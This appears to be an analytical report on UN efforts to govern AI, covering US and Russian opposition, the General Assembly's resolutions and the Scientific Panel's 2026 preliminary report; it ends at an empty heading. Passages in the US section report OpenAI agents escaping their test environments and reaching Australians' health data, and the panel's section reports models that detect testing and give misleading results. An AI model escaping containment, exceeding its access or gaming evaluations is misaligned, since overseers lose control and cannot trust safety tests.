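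Supporters see this work as a complement to the G7 and the OECD. Camelli and de Mooij argue that the smaller bodies can move faster on technical standards, while only the UN can bring every government together with companies and the public. The UN and the OECD announced closer cooperation on AI on the day governments adopted the Compact. But the UN's breadth, which gives it legitimacy, also makes agreement harder, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) concedes, and the resulting text can be limited to points nobody objects to.

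The arrangement also suits some countries better than others. Germany and Japan belong to the G7, the OECD and the UN, so they lose little if the smaller groups write the detailed rules. Of the three, most African countries belong only to the UN. If the baseline came largely from OECD and G7 texts, they would be expected to accept standards they did not help write, which is what the Group of 77 complains about. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay could fairly reply that starting again would take years. Their proposal would be easier for the Group of 77 to accept if governments could amend the borrowed texts at the UN before adopting them.

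### Company seats, weak powers and overlap

Governments' reluctance to pay for an agency with powers of inspection is enough to explain why the Advisory Body advised against creating one yet. Four of the body's 39 members were senior executives at large technology companies, some of which the agency would have inspected: Manyika at Google, Natasha Crampton at Microsoft, Mira Murati at OpenAI and Hiroaki Kitano at Sony. Their membership is awkward, but it is weak evidence that companies steered the outcome. They were a small minority, they sat beside Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for auditing AI datasets, and the report that all the members signed up to declares that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified".

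Companies have a more lasting influence over a UN that only informs and connects, because they hold most of the information about frontier systems and the UN cannot make them share it. If a company withholds a test result, the panel must work without it.

The lack of power is generally the more serious objection. The Advisory Body complained that compliance in AI governance "often rests on voluntarism", yet nearly everything it recommended is also voluntary. Its best answer was the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering without a treaty. The task force's members review one another's laws, and countries that do badly suffer because banks and investors treat them with suspicion. This shows that rules can have force without being binding. But the G7 founded the task force in 1989, and its members controlled access to the financial markets that everyone else needed,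 while the Global Dialogue has no comparable control. The example better supports starting with a small group of powerful states.

Critics can also point to overlap. The UN's panel and the separate International AI Safety Report cover many of the same risks, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led both. The Advisory Body hoped that a single small office would cost less than several secretariats and would stop UN bodies from working at cross purposes. UN bodies showed little sign of such coordination in July 2026, when the Global Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society all took place in Geneva within five days. The small delegations that had asked the UN not to hold sessions in parallel had to choose which events to attend, while large delegations could send someone to each.

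## The case against governing AI through the United Nations

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global structures around it (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Most of the leading developers are American and the United States has a veto in the Council, so its objection would matter even if every other government disagreed.

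### From sponsor to opponent

Two years earlier the United States was leading the UN's work on AI. In March 2024 Linda Thomas-Greenfield, President Biden's ambassador, said the first Assembly resolution on AI aimed to build "international consensus on a shared approach" to designing and using the technology, AP (2024) reported. That December the United States convened a Security Council meeting on AI. Secretary of State Antony Blinken praised the use of AI to find medicines and predict disasters, but warned that it could make cyberattacks more destructive and help repressive governments target journalists, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. Britain's deputy ambassador thanked the Americans for their "international leadership" on AI governance (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

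The policy changed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris the following month, and Kratsios later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

The United States took longer to break with the UN on AI. In August 2025 it let the resolution creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue pass without a vote. On 23 September Trump offered the UN a part in an AI system to verify that countries obey the treaty banning biological weapons, and said he hoped it could "play a constructive role", according to dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*. But the next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI, according to an approving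 summary in the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's members, and Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

Across its speeches since then, the administration has argued that AI is mainly a source of growth, and that central rules would slow that growth and could serve censors or rival states. It has also argued that bodies that don't answer to voters should not set such rules, and that partnerships among willing states work better.

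### Growth and the cost of central rules

Trump expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and told the Assembly that he would not stifle it (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI cannot improve people's lives if it is "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control".

This argument has considerable merit. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it means more people die, including in poor countries. India and Nigeria also put development first when they spoke to the Assembly. The UN is also slow. More than two years after the Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel, the panel has yet to publish its first comprehensive report, and rules negotiated at that speed could easily be obsolete by the time they take effect.

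Other governments replied that growth depends on safety. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that countries can get AI's full benefits only if regulation is in place, Shang and Tan reported. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the early atomic age. The history of nuclear power gives their argument some support, since a single accident can set back the industry in distant countries. Italy closed all its reactors in the years after the Chernobyl disaster.

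The heads of two leading AI companies also disagreed with Trump, although they have more to gain from growth than almost anyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026) reports that both wanted governments to act because they did not think self-regulation was enough. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had published an essay asking companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access.

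Their testimony may be self-interested, because costly rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown, but he profits when companies train more models. The warnings still deserve some weight, because a slowdown would also cost the companies that asked for it.

Amodei's requests were also fairly narrow. According to ABC News, he asked for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control. Testing whether a frontier model can help design a pathogen need not delay a hospital's scheduling software. The growth argument is therefore strong against a general UN rulebook for AI but much weaker against a few shared tests for the most capable systems.

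Trump also argued that the people who now fear AI are the same people who said "we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming. Borenstein points out that the 2018 UN climate report Trump had in mind never said that. Trump's argument would be stronger if it rested on disasters that experts did predict and that never came. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. But some of the evidence about AI is no longer a forecast, since OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July. That incident doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, but it makes the risk harder to dismiss as a "hoax", the word Trump used on social media.

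### Censorship and rivals

In Paris, Vance promised that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that the UN and other international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In June 2026 Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed "the myth of AI global governance", naming the UN together with WAICO, China's new organisation (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

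Governments could use a UN text on "harmful" AI content to pursue their critics. Many UN members censor their own citizens, and each of them has the same vote in the General Assembly as a democracy. Human rights groups warned of the same danger in the UN convention against cybercrime, which Russia began the campaign for, but the Assembly adopted it in December 2024.

The danger is greatest for rules about what AI systems may tell people. It is much smaller for tests of whether a model can help make a weapon or evade its operators' control, although governments would still have to keep the details of the tests from hostile states.

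Staying away is also unlikely to reduce China's influence. The United States led the drafting of the 2024 resolution and could start from its own wording. If American diplomats refuse to negotiate, China faces one fewer powerful opponent. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, already presents his country as the defender of free choice. He told the Council in September that every country should be able to choose its AI technology, and criticised unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony" and force others to take sides. He recommended open-source models, which Chinese companies supply and anyone can download and adapt.

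### Who answers to the voters

Trump's speech to the Assembly also attacked the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026). Americans can vote out a president or a member of Congress who regulates AI badly, but not a UN official. Landau added that "governments didn't build the frontier of technology here. Our companies did."

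The principle is sound, but the UN has little power to violate it. Since the Assembly can only recommend and the United States can veto Council resolutions, no UN body can impose AI rules on Americans against the will of their elected government. A treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. UN texts could still affect American companies if other countries copied them into law and applied them to products sold in their markets. But those countries can already regulate their own markets without the UN.

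The American position faces a harder problem because AI accidents can cross borders. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, warned the Council of AI that escapes human control, a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). The White House says it rejects global governance in pursuit of "real AI sovereignty" (the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). But Australia is also sovereign. An OpenAI agent reached Australians' health statistics, and Australians can't vote in American elections. If sovereignty means that a people should control what happens to it, the principle supports Australia's claim to a say.

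American officials could answer that their own government will supervise these companies, and it has the power to do so. Trump has claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and Roytburg reports that the administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. So the administration accepts government power over AI developers but wants it to stay in American hands. That reassures other countries only if they can predict how Washington will use this power, and Trump has written that the only safeguard AI needs is a "high IQ" president.

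### "Innovation sovereignty" and willing partners

The administration set out its alternative in June 2026, at the second summit of Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, criticised governments that try to build and control every layer of AI technology within their own borders. He proposed "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant the ability "to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". Each country would specialise, for example in chip-manufacturing equipment, minerals or energy, and trade with partners it trusts. According to IANS, Landau said that more than 20 countries supported the initiative's declaration on AI opportunity.

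Few countries could afford to build the whole supply chain themselves, so Helberg's advice is sensible for most of them. The American offer also compares well with what the UN can provide. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wants its allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology", and American companies have chips and models to sell, whereas the UN's proposed AI fund doesn't exist yet. This probably helps explain why five members of the Group of 77 joined Pax Silica that month.

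But innovation sovereignty offers little to a country with no minerals, industry or researchers to bring to the partnership. A country that joins will still depend on American suppliers, and a later American government could restrict what they sell. The South Centre had warned developing countries about this kind of dependence.

Supply-chain partnerships also do little about accidents. China is outside Pax Silica, and a dangerous system could come from a Chinese laboratory as easily as from an American one. The Trump administration seems to accept this, because in September it reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. Deals with a rival can evidently be worthwhile, and the administration made this one without the UN.

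Not all of America's partners share its view. Britain belongs to Pax Silica, yet its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI. Germany, Canada and other countries joined Finland and Norway's appeal for stronger oversight, which the United States did not support (Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). China did not support it either. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI development to accelerate without government ground rules.

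The United States can still be right even if few governments agree with it. Governments can also want global rules without wanting the UN to write them. Burnham, for example, plans to pursue his through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The American case is most convincing as an argument against the UN in particular, and less so as an argument against international rules of any kind.

### Russia's objection

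Russia also opposes giving an international body control over AI, but it is willing to discuss AI at the UN. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, told the Council in September that the first way to reduce AI's risks is to keep humans in control of what it does. According to Shang and Tan, he said that each state should decide on those controls itself and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

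"Intergovernmental" means that states negotiate, while companies, scientists and campaigners have at most a secondary role. A consensus rule would let Russia hold up texts even in the General Assembly, so it could take part in every meeting with little risk of producing a rule it had to accept. Russia's record fits this reading. In September 2024 it tried to amend the Pact for the Future, which contains the Global Digital Compact, to stress that the UN must not intervene in domestic affairs. The Assembly declined to consider the amendment.

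Repkin's conditions are defensible, because governments have to enforce any rules and are more likely to enforce those they have agreed to. But governments don't have most of the information about frontier AI. At that same meeting, Altman and Amodei could describe their own companies' systems and Bengio could speak for the scientists, which no ambassador could have done as well. Strictly intergovernmental talks would get such evidence second-hand. That would hurt Russia, which has no frontier developer, less than the countries trying to write workable tests.

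Russia and the United States therefore agree that control of AI should be national, but they would obstruct the UN in different ways. American officials want to keep AI governance off the UN's agenda, while Russian officials would keep it there under conditions that make a strong result unlikely.

### What the United States still takes part in

The United States has left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council under Trump, but it has not left the UN. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, former American diplomat Esther Brimmer notes that Trump did not threaten to leave in his September speech, and that his administration had just paid part of its overdue dues. Trump also thanked the Security Council for condemning Iranian attacks on shipping. According to Brimmer, the administration sees peace and security as the UN's main and preferably only purpose.

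Kratsios has addressed the Security Council on AI two years in a row. The United States also remains a member of the ITU, the UN's agency for technical standards, whose head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American. It endorsed the non-binding declaration of the New Delhi summit, even though Kratsios rejected global governance there. Outside the UN, it will host the G20 this December and the G7 in 2027.

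American diplomats still take part where they hold a veto, where the work is technical or where the text is voluntary. France was shrewd to present frontier AI as a threat to peace, because this took the subject to the Security Council, the part of the UN that Trump's administration values most.

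## What all member states have agreed in writing

Between March 2024 and August 2025, the General Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI. The United States led the first and China the second. The third was the Global Digital Compact, and the fourth set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly adopted all four without a vote, so every member state has accepted, or at least let pass, the same wording. The texts give a fair indication of how specific 193 governments can be when any of them can delay an agreement.

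Assembly resolutions are numbered by session, then by their order within that session. A new session starts each September. Resolution 78/265, for example, is the 265th resolution of the 78th session, which began in September 2023.

### An American resolution and a Chinese one

The United States proposed resolution 78/265. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa but not China, India or Russia. By the time the Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024, more than 120 other countries had backed the US text, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a page from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

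The resolution's firmest demand is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly calls on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. But the resolution does not name any such systems or make anyone responsible for identifying them, so a government that uses facial recognition to track its critics can reply that its system is lawful.

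Paragraph 6 lists 17 measures, including testing systems for risks before release, letting users and outsiders report flaws and incidents, labelling AI-generated content where feasible, and protecting personal data. A regulator could build a decent national law from this list. However, the Assembly only "encourages" states to adopt the measures, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities, so it is hard to say that a state adopting none of them has broken a commitment. The Assembly asks even less of companies. It encourages them to obey the laws that apply to them, which they already have to do, and to follow the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

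The American text also deals at length with poorer countries. Paragraph 4 calls on states to help them with funding, skills, computing power and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". This standard UN phrase means that nobody has to hand over technology unless they accept the price and conditions.

China's resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors after four rounds of consultations, according to China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). Almost all of its 15 paragraphs concern capacity-building. In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), states encourage one another to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and technology transfer, again on mutually agreed terms. This is aimed mainly at developed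 countries, but also at developing countries "in a position to do so", which presumably includes China. The resolution sets no funding amount or target. The only task with a deadline went to the Secretary-General, who had to report on the difficulties of developing countries by the end of the session that closed in September 2026.

The Chinese text affirms that governments must respect human rights, but unlike paragraph 5 of the American text, it does not ask anyone to stop using a harmful system. China also obtained less for the UN than its diplomats had asked for in 2023. Paragraph 12 of the Chinese text supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation, not in setting principles for AI.

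The two resolutions are otherwise closer than the rivalry between their sponsors would suggest. The American resolution of March recognised a need for collaboration to provide a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Paragraph 6 of the Chinese resolution of July used the same phrase with a stronger verb, calling on the international community to provide such an environment. The paragraph may well be a complaint about American export controls, though Washington had already accepted the phrase.

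Both resolutions exclude military AI, as does the resolution of August 2025. The exclusion probably made consensus much easier to reach. It also leaves a large gap, since civilian and military AI are hard to separate.

### The Global Digital Compact

The Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, is a long agreement on peace, development and reform of the UN. Most of its provisions on civilian AI are in an annex, the Global Digital Compact, whose fifth objective is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". In the first draft, the objective began with "govern", as Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* records. By June, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), negotiators had changed this to "enhance", a weaker verb because states can enhance governance just by improving what already exists.

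The AI objective in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* has fourteen paragraphs. In the first two, governments recognise the need for a balanced, risk-based approach to AI with every country represented, and acknowledge efforts under way elsewhere. In the third, they commit to share AI's benefits and reduce its risks in line with international law, citing UNESCO's ethics recommendation as a guide. In the fourth, they promise to govern AI in the public interest and address its effects on jobs and the environment. In the fifth, they give the UN "an important role" in "shaping, enabling and supporting" AI governance, which is closer to the Advisory Body's idea of the UN as a connector than to the main forum that the Group of 77 wants.

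The sixth paragraph sets four aims: to study where AI is heading, make national rules compatible, build capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight. In the seventh, governments commit to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and in the eighth they arrange talks to settle the details.

In the ninth, governments ask standards bodies to work together, and in the tenth they promise to promote AI that preserves languages and cultures. The next three concern help for developing countries, such as shared data, training and affordable computing power. In the last, governments call for more investment and ask the Secretary-General for ways to finance capacity-building.

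An outsider can easily check whether governments kept the promises in the seventh, eighth and fourteenth paragraphs. The promises in the other paragraphs are too general to check easily. For example, a government could claim to be promoting "robust human oversight" whether it licenses frontier developers or only publishes an information leaflet.

The Compact's commitments on online safety and data come with a deadline of 2030, but the AI objective has no such deadline. The dates in the Compact that affect AI are mostly for UN officials and processes:

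- By September 2025, the Assembly's president had to appoint two facilitators for the talks on the panel and the dialogue, and the Secretary-General had to submit financing options and propose a permanent digital office. All three happened.
- By September 2027, a UN working group on data governance should report to the Assembly.
- In the session that begins in September 2027, governments will review the whole Compact.

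Outside the Compact's fifth objective, governments also "urgently" call on technology companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models and to label AI-generated material. They again set no date, and companies may choose whether to endorse the Compact.

### Russia's attempt to stop the Pact

The Pact nearly failed on the morning of its adoption. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reported that Guterres had three speeches ready, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, proposed an amendment. IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, names Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. According to the United Nations (2024), the amendment would have barred intervention in matters of national sovereignty and put talks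 between governments first, at the expense of civil society and companies.

The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and 143 countries agreed. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted against the motion. Fifteen countries abstained, including China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, according to the Armenian news outlet 1lurer (2024). The vote was on whether to consider the amendment, although some accounts describe it as a vote on the amendment itself or on the Pact.

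The Assembly then adopted the Pact by consensus, without a vote, but TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Moscow was distancing itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact. A small group therefore has little power on the last day if the majority is willing to vote. African governments were essential to that majority. They had won much of what they wanted on development and reform, and Russia was threatening to reopen the whole package.

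### What negotiators gave up in 2025

The Compact left the design of the panel and the dialogue to later talks. Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, and Spain's, Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led these talks from January 2025. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), diplomats went through the first full draft five times, and the two ambassadors then issued four revisions.

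The early drafts contained more institutions. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the ambassadors' March proposal for a panel with two committees, one of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General to run the work and one of 40 advisers elected by the Assembly. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that in May they replaced this with a single panel of 40, chosen by an independent committee, and added a "Plenary on AI". The Plenary would have been a permanent part of the Assembly, meeting twice a year to discuss the panel's work. By 4 June the ambassadors had dropped both the selection committee and the Plenary.

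Losing the Plenary probably mattered more. Governments now have two days a year for the Dialogue and up to two sessions in the Assembly with the panel's co-chairs, but no standing AI body where diplomats could build knowledge between meetings.

Other deletions mattered less than they might seem. The March draft would have had the panel assess AI's "capabilities" and identify "model biases", according to ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce's response to the draft. Neither term is in the final resolution, but its wording was still broad enough for the panel to cover capabilities in its first report, including how quickly AI agents are improving at software work.

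Campaigners and developing countries both disliked the June draft, for nearly opposite reasons. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, called it a "clear regression" because it gave governments more control over appointments and reduced the role of other participants. The group's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) also reported that the draft was unacceptable to the Group of 77 and China, which wanted more help for developing countries and emphasised the primacy of states.

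The next draft, on 24 June, addressed some of the Group of 77's priorities. Earlier that month, the Dialogue's agenda had mentioned capacity only in the phrase "capacity gaps". Negotiators now added a passage on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, taken almost word for word from the Compact. They also made open-source AI a topic and added a paragraph on how UN agencies should help, which closely follows paragraph 9 of China's 2024 resolution. The draft provided no extra money, since the UN still had to support both bodies "within existing resources".

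Some of the wording became stronger. The early June draft encouraged candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final resolution requires them to. Governments also protected their own influence by restoring two provisions that the July draft had dropped, a limit on panel members of the same nationality and a reference to governments' nominations.

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put what they called the final draft under a "silence procedure", which meant that it would stand unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The text changed again before its adoption on 26 August, presumably because at least one government objected. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, told the Assembly that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus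 as proof that the UN was still relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### One paragraph in five versions

The hardest question for negotiators in 2025 was whether the new Dialogue should lead to an agreement between governments. They addressed it in what became paragraph 8, and they changed their minds several times.

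| Date in 2025 | Who would lead | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Co-chairs of a Dialogue held in New York | A declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt |
| 4 June | Not specified | A "substantive chapter" on AI in the Compact's review |
| 24 June | Two facilitators appointed for the purpose | An Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review |
| 17 July | The facilitators of the Compact's review | A negotiated declaration of "common understandings" |
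| 26 August (final) | Co-chairs of the second Dialogue | "Common understandings on priority areas", after consultations |

The wording became much weaker in early June, when the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) provided only for a chapter in a wider review. Three weeks later it was at its strongest yet, because the United Nations' third revision provided for a separate resolution with a deadline. That was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), and negotiators weakened the wording twice more.

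They made two important changes in July and August. They replaced the resolution with a declaration, and then with "common understandings", which could be a few paragraphs in somebody's summary. They also replaced "negotiations" with "consultations". In a negotiation, governments bargain over each line and take responsibility for the result, whereas in consultations a chair listens to them and tries to work out what they could accept.

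The final version in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) still has some force, because the co-chairs must hold the consultations and the purpose is "to agree". But any agreement will be only "an input" to the review of the Compact, and the co-chairs will have done what the Assembly asked even if they find that governments agree on nothing.

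### Later texts and the 2027 review

In December 2025 the Assembly addressed AI again in a broader text on digital policy, which came out of a review marking twenty years since the World Summit on the Information Society. That summit, held in 2003 and 2005, set the UN's early goals for internet access and digital development. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* reports that governments welcomed the new panel and dialogue and asked that the Compact's review consider how well the two digital processes fit together. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that they also asked UN agencies for a joint plan and set the summit's next review for 2035. These provisions add no new duties for AI developers or the governments that host them. Consensus on AI ended in February 2026, when the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

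Governments could next agree to something firmer at the meeting to review the Compact. The Assembly's current president is due to appoint facilitators before September 2027 to consult governments on how the meeting will work, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*. UN staff have begun collecting data for a progress report, which will inform the review along with the panel's findings. A separate review of the Pact follows in 2028.

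The same meeting could decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Under the June 2025 draft, governments "shall" review both bodies. Under the final resolution, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on their future, with no indication of what happens if it decides nothing. A government that wants to end either body could therefore try to delay the decision instead of openly arguing for closure.

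### Whether anyone has acted differently

Diplomats choose the verbs in UN resolutions carefully, and in these texts almost all the strong ones apply to the UN itself. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly "establishes" two bodies, "decides" when they meet and "requests" work from the Secretary-General, but it "encourages" governments and companies to help pay for this. The American resolution of 2024 contains no "decides" or "requests", and its firmest words to states are "calls upon" and "urges".

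The UN has largely carried out these instructions. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) reported that the Assembly's president launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, in the week the resolution specified. The first full meeting took place in Geneva the following July. So 193 governments can agree on specifics when they are deciding the design and timetable of a UN body.

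The earlier texts have also shaped later ones. The Chinese resolution repeats the American definition of an AI system's life cycle, and the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in all four agreements. This saves time, because negotiators can reuse words that every government has already approved. It also makes it slightly awkward for diplomats to object to a phrase their governments accepted before. But reusing old wording can also limit what later agreements achieve, because it is easier to defend "on mutually agreed terms" for the fourth time than to negotiate an obligation to share technology.

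There is much less evidence that the texts have changed what governments do. China and Zambia held a high-level meeting to follow up the capacity-building resolution, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, and China has since pledged training places for developing countries. China might easily have done both without a resolution. It sponsored the text because it already wanted to be seen as a provider of such help, so its policy probably led to the resolution.

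American conduct is more telling, because the United States took actions that are hard to reconcile with what it had accepted. It tightened its controls on exports of chip technology to China in December 2024, five months after the Assembly called for a non-discriminatory business environment. American officials could reply that the controls concern military uses, which the resolution does not cover. The larger change came under President Trump. In the resolution that the United States had drafted, the Assembly acknowledged that the UN "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI. His administration abandoned that position, and it did not have to withdraw from any agreement to do so.

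## Whether the Scientific Panel can supply evidence governments trust

In an August 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Scientific Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, meaning one that informs governments about AI without telling them what to do. It also asked for shorter thematic briefs whenever the panel sees a need for them. The members assess existing research and do no experiments. They can study whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but they can't study military uses of AI because the panel is limited to civilian AI.

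The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff are not eligible. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

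### How Guterres and the Assembly chose the members

The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to China Daily's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, therefore hold only four of the 40 seats.

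The Assembly voted on the whole list at once on 12 February because the United States had asked for a recorded vote. The list passed with 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 member states did not vote, which is common at the UN and does not necessarily mean that they object.

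Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Such ties do not disqualify a member under the panel's rules, which require disclosure and leave the Secretary-General and the Assembly to decide how much an interest matters.

### What the panel found in three months

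The members first met in March 2026. After a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven areas: the science of AI; its uses in research, health, education and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance. It warns above all that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do.

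The report's best-known figure is that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months. It comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long human experts need for a set of tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. On the panel's chart, this length was doubling every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has been doubling every 4.6 months. The panel attributed the finding to "one study", but *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, dropped that caveat and reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling. An AI system could improve this fast at programming and much more slowly at law or nursing.

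The panel found that the United States leads in computing power, with China a distant second. This finding is based on the 500 largest clusters that researchers know about, so it leaves out any that their owners keep secret. The United States also led in notable AI models in 2025, when its institutions produced 59, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies accounted for 91 per cent of notable models.

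The panel is pessimistic about safety testing. Companies design most of the tests for their own models and choose most of the data that government experts see. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and produce misleading results. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", because if they wait for clear evidence, it may arrive too late to be useful.

Much of the report has little to do with frontier AI. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in maths practice by 48 per cent, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave hints improved practice performance by 127 per cent and did less harm to learning. A health minister in Addis Ababa may well find the report's evidence on translation more useful than a doubling time. For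 speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The panel reports conflicting evidence on AI's effect on jobs without trying to resolve it. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent, whereas Danish data show almost no effect.

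The panel doesn't always avoid recommendations. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that a UN platform is a "promising option" for talks with developers. It also suggests that Guterres's proposed global fund "may help" poorer countries. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, treats the fund as the panel's "proposed response". More awkwardly, the panel starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for risks on this scale. The United States rejects that political opinion, so its officials have a reason to doubt the panel's science.

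### The Hugging Face incident

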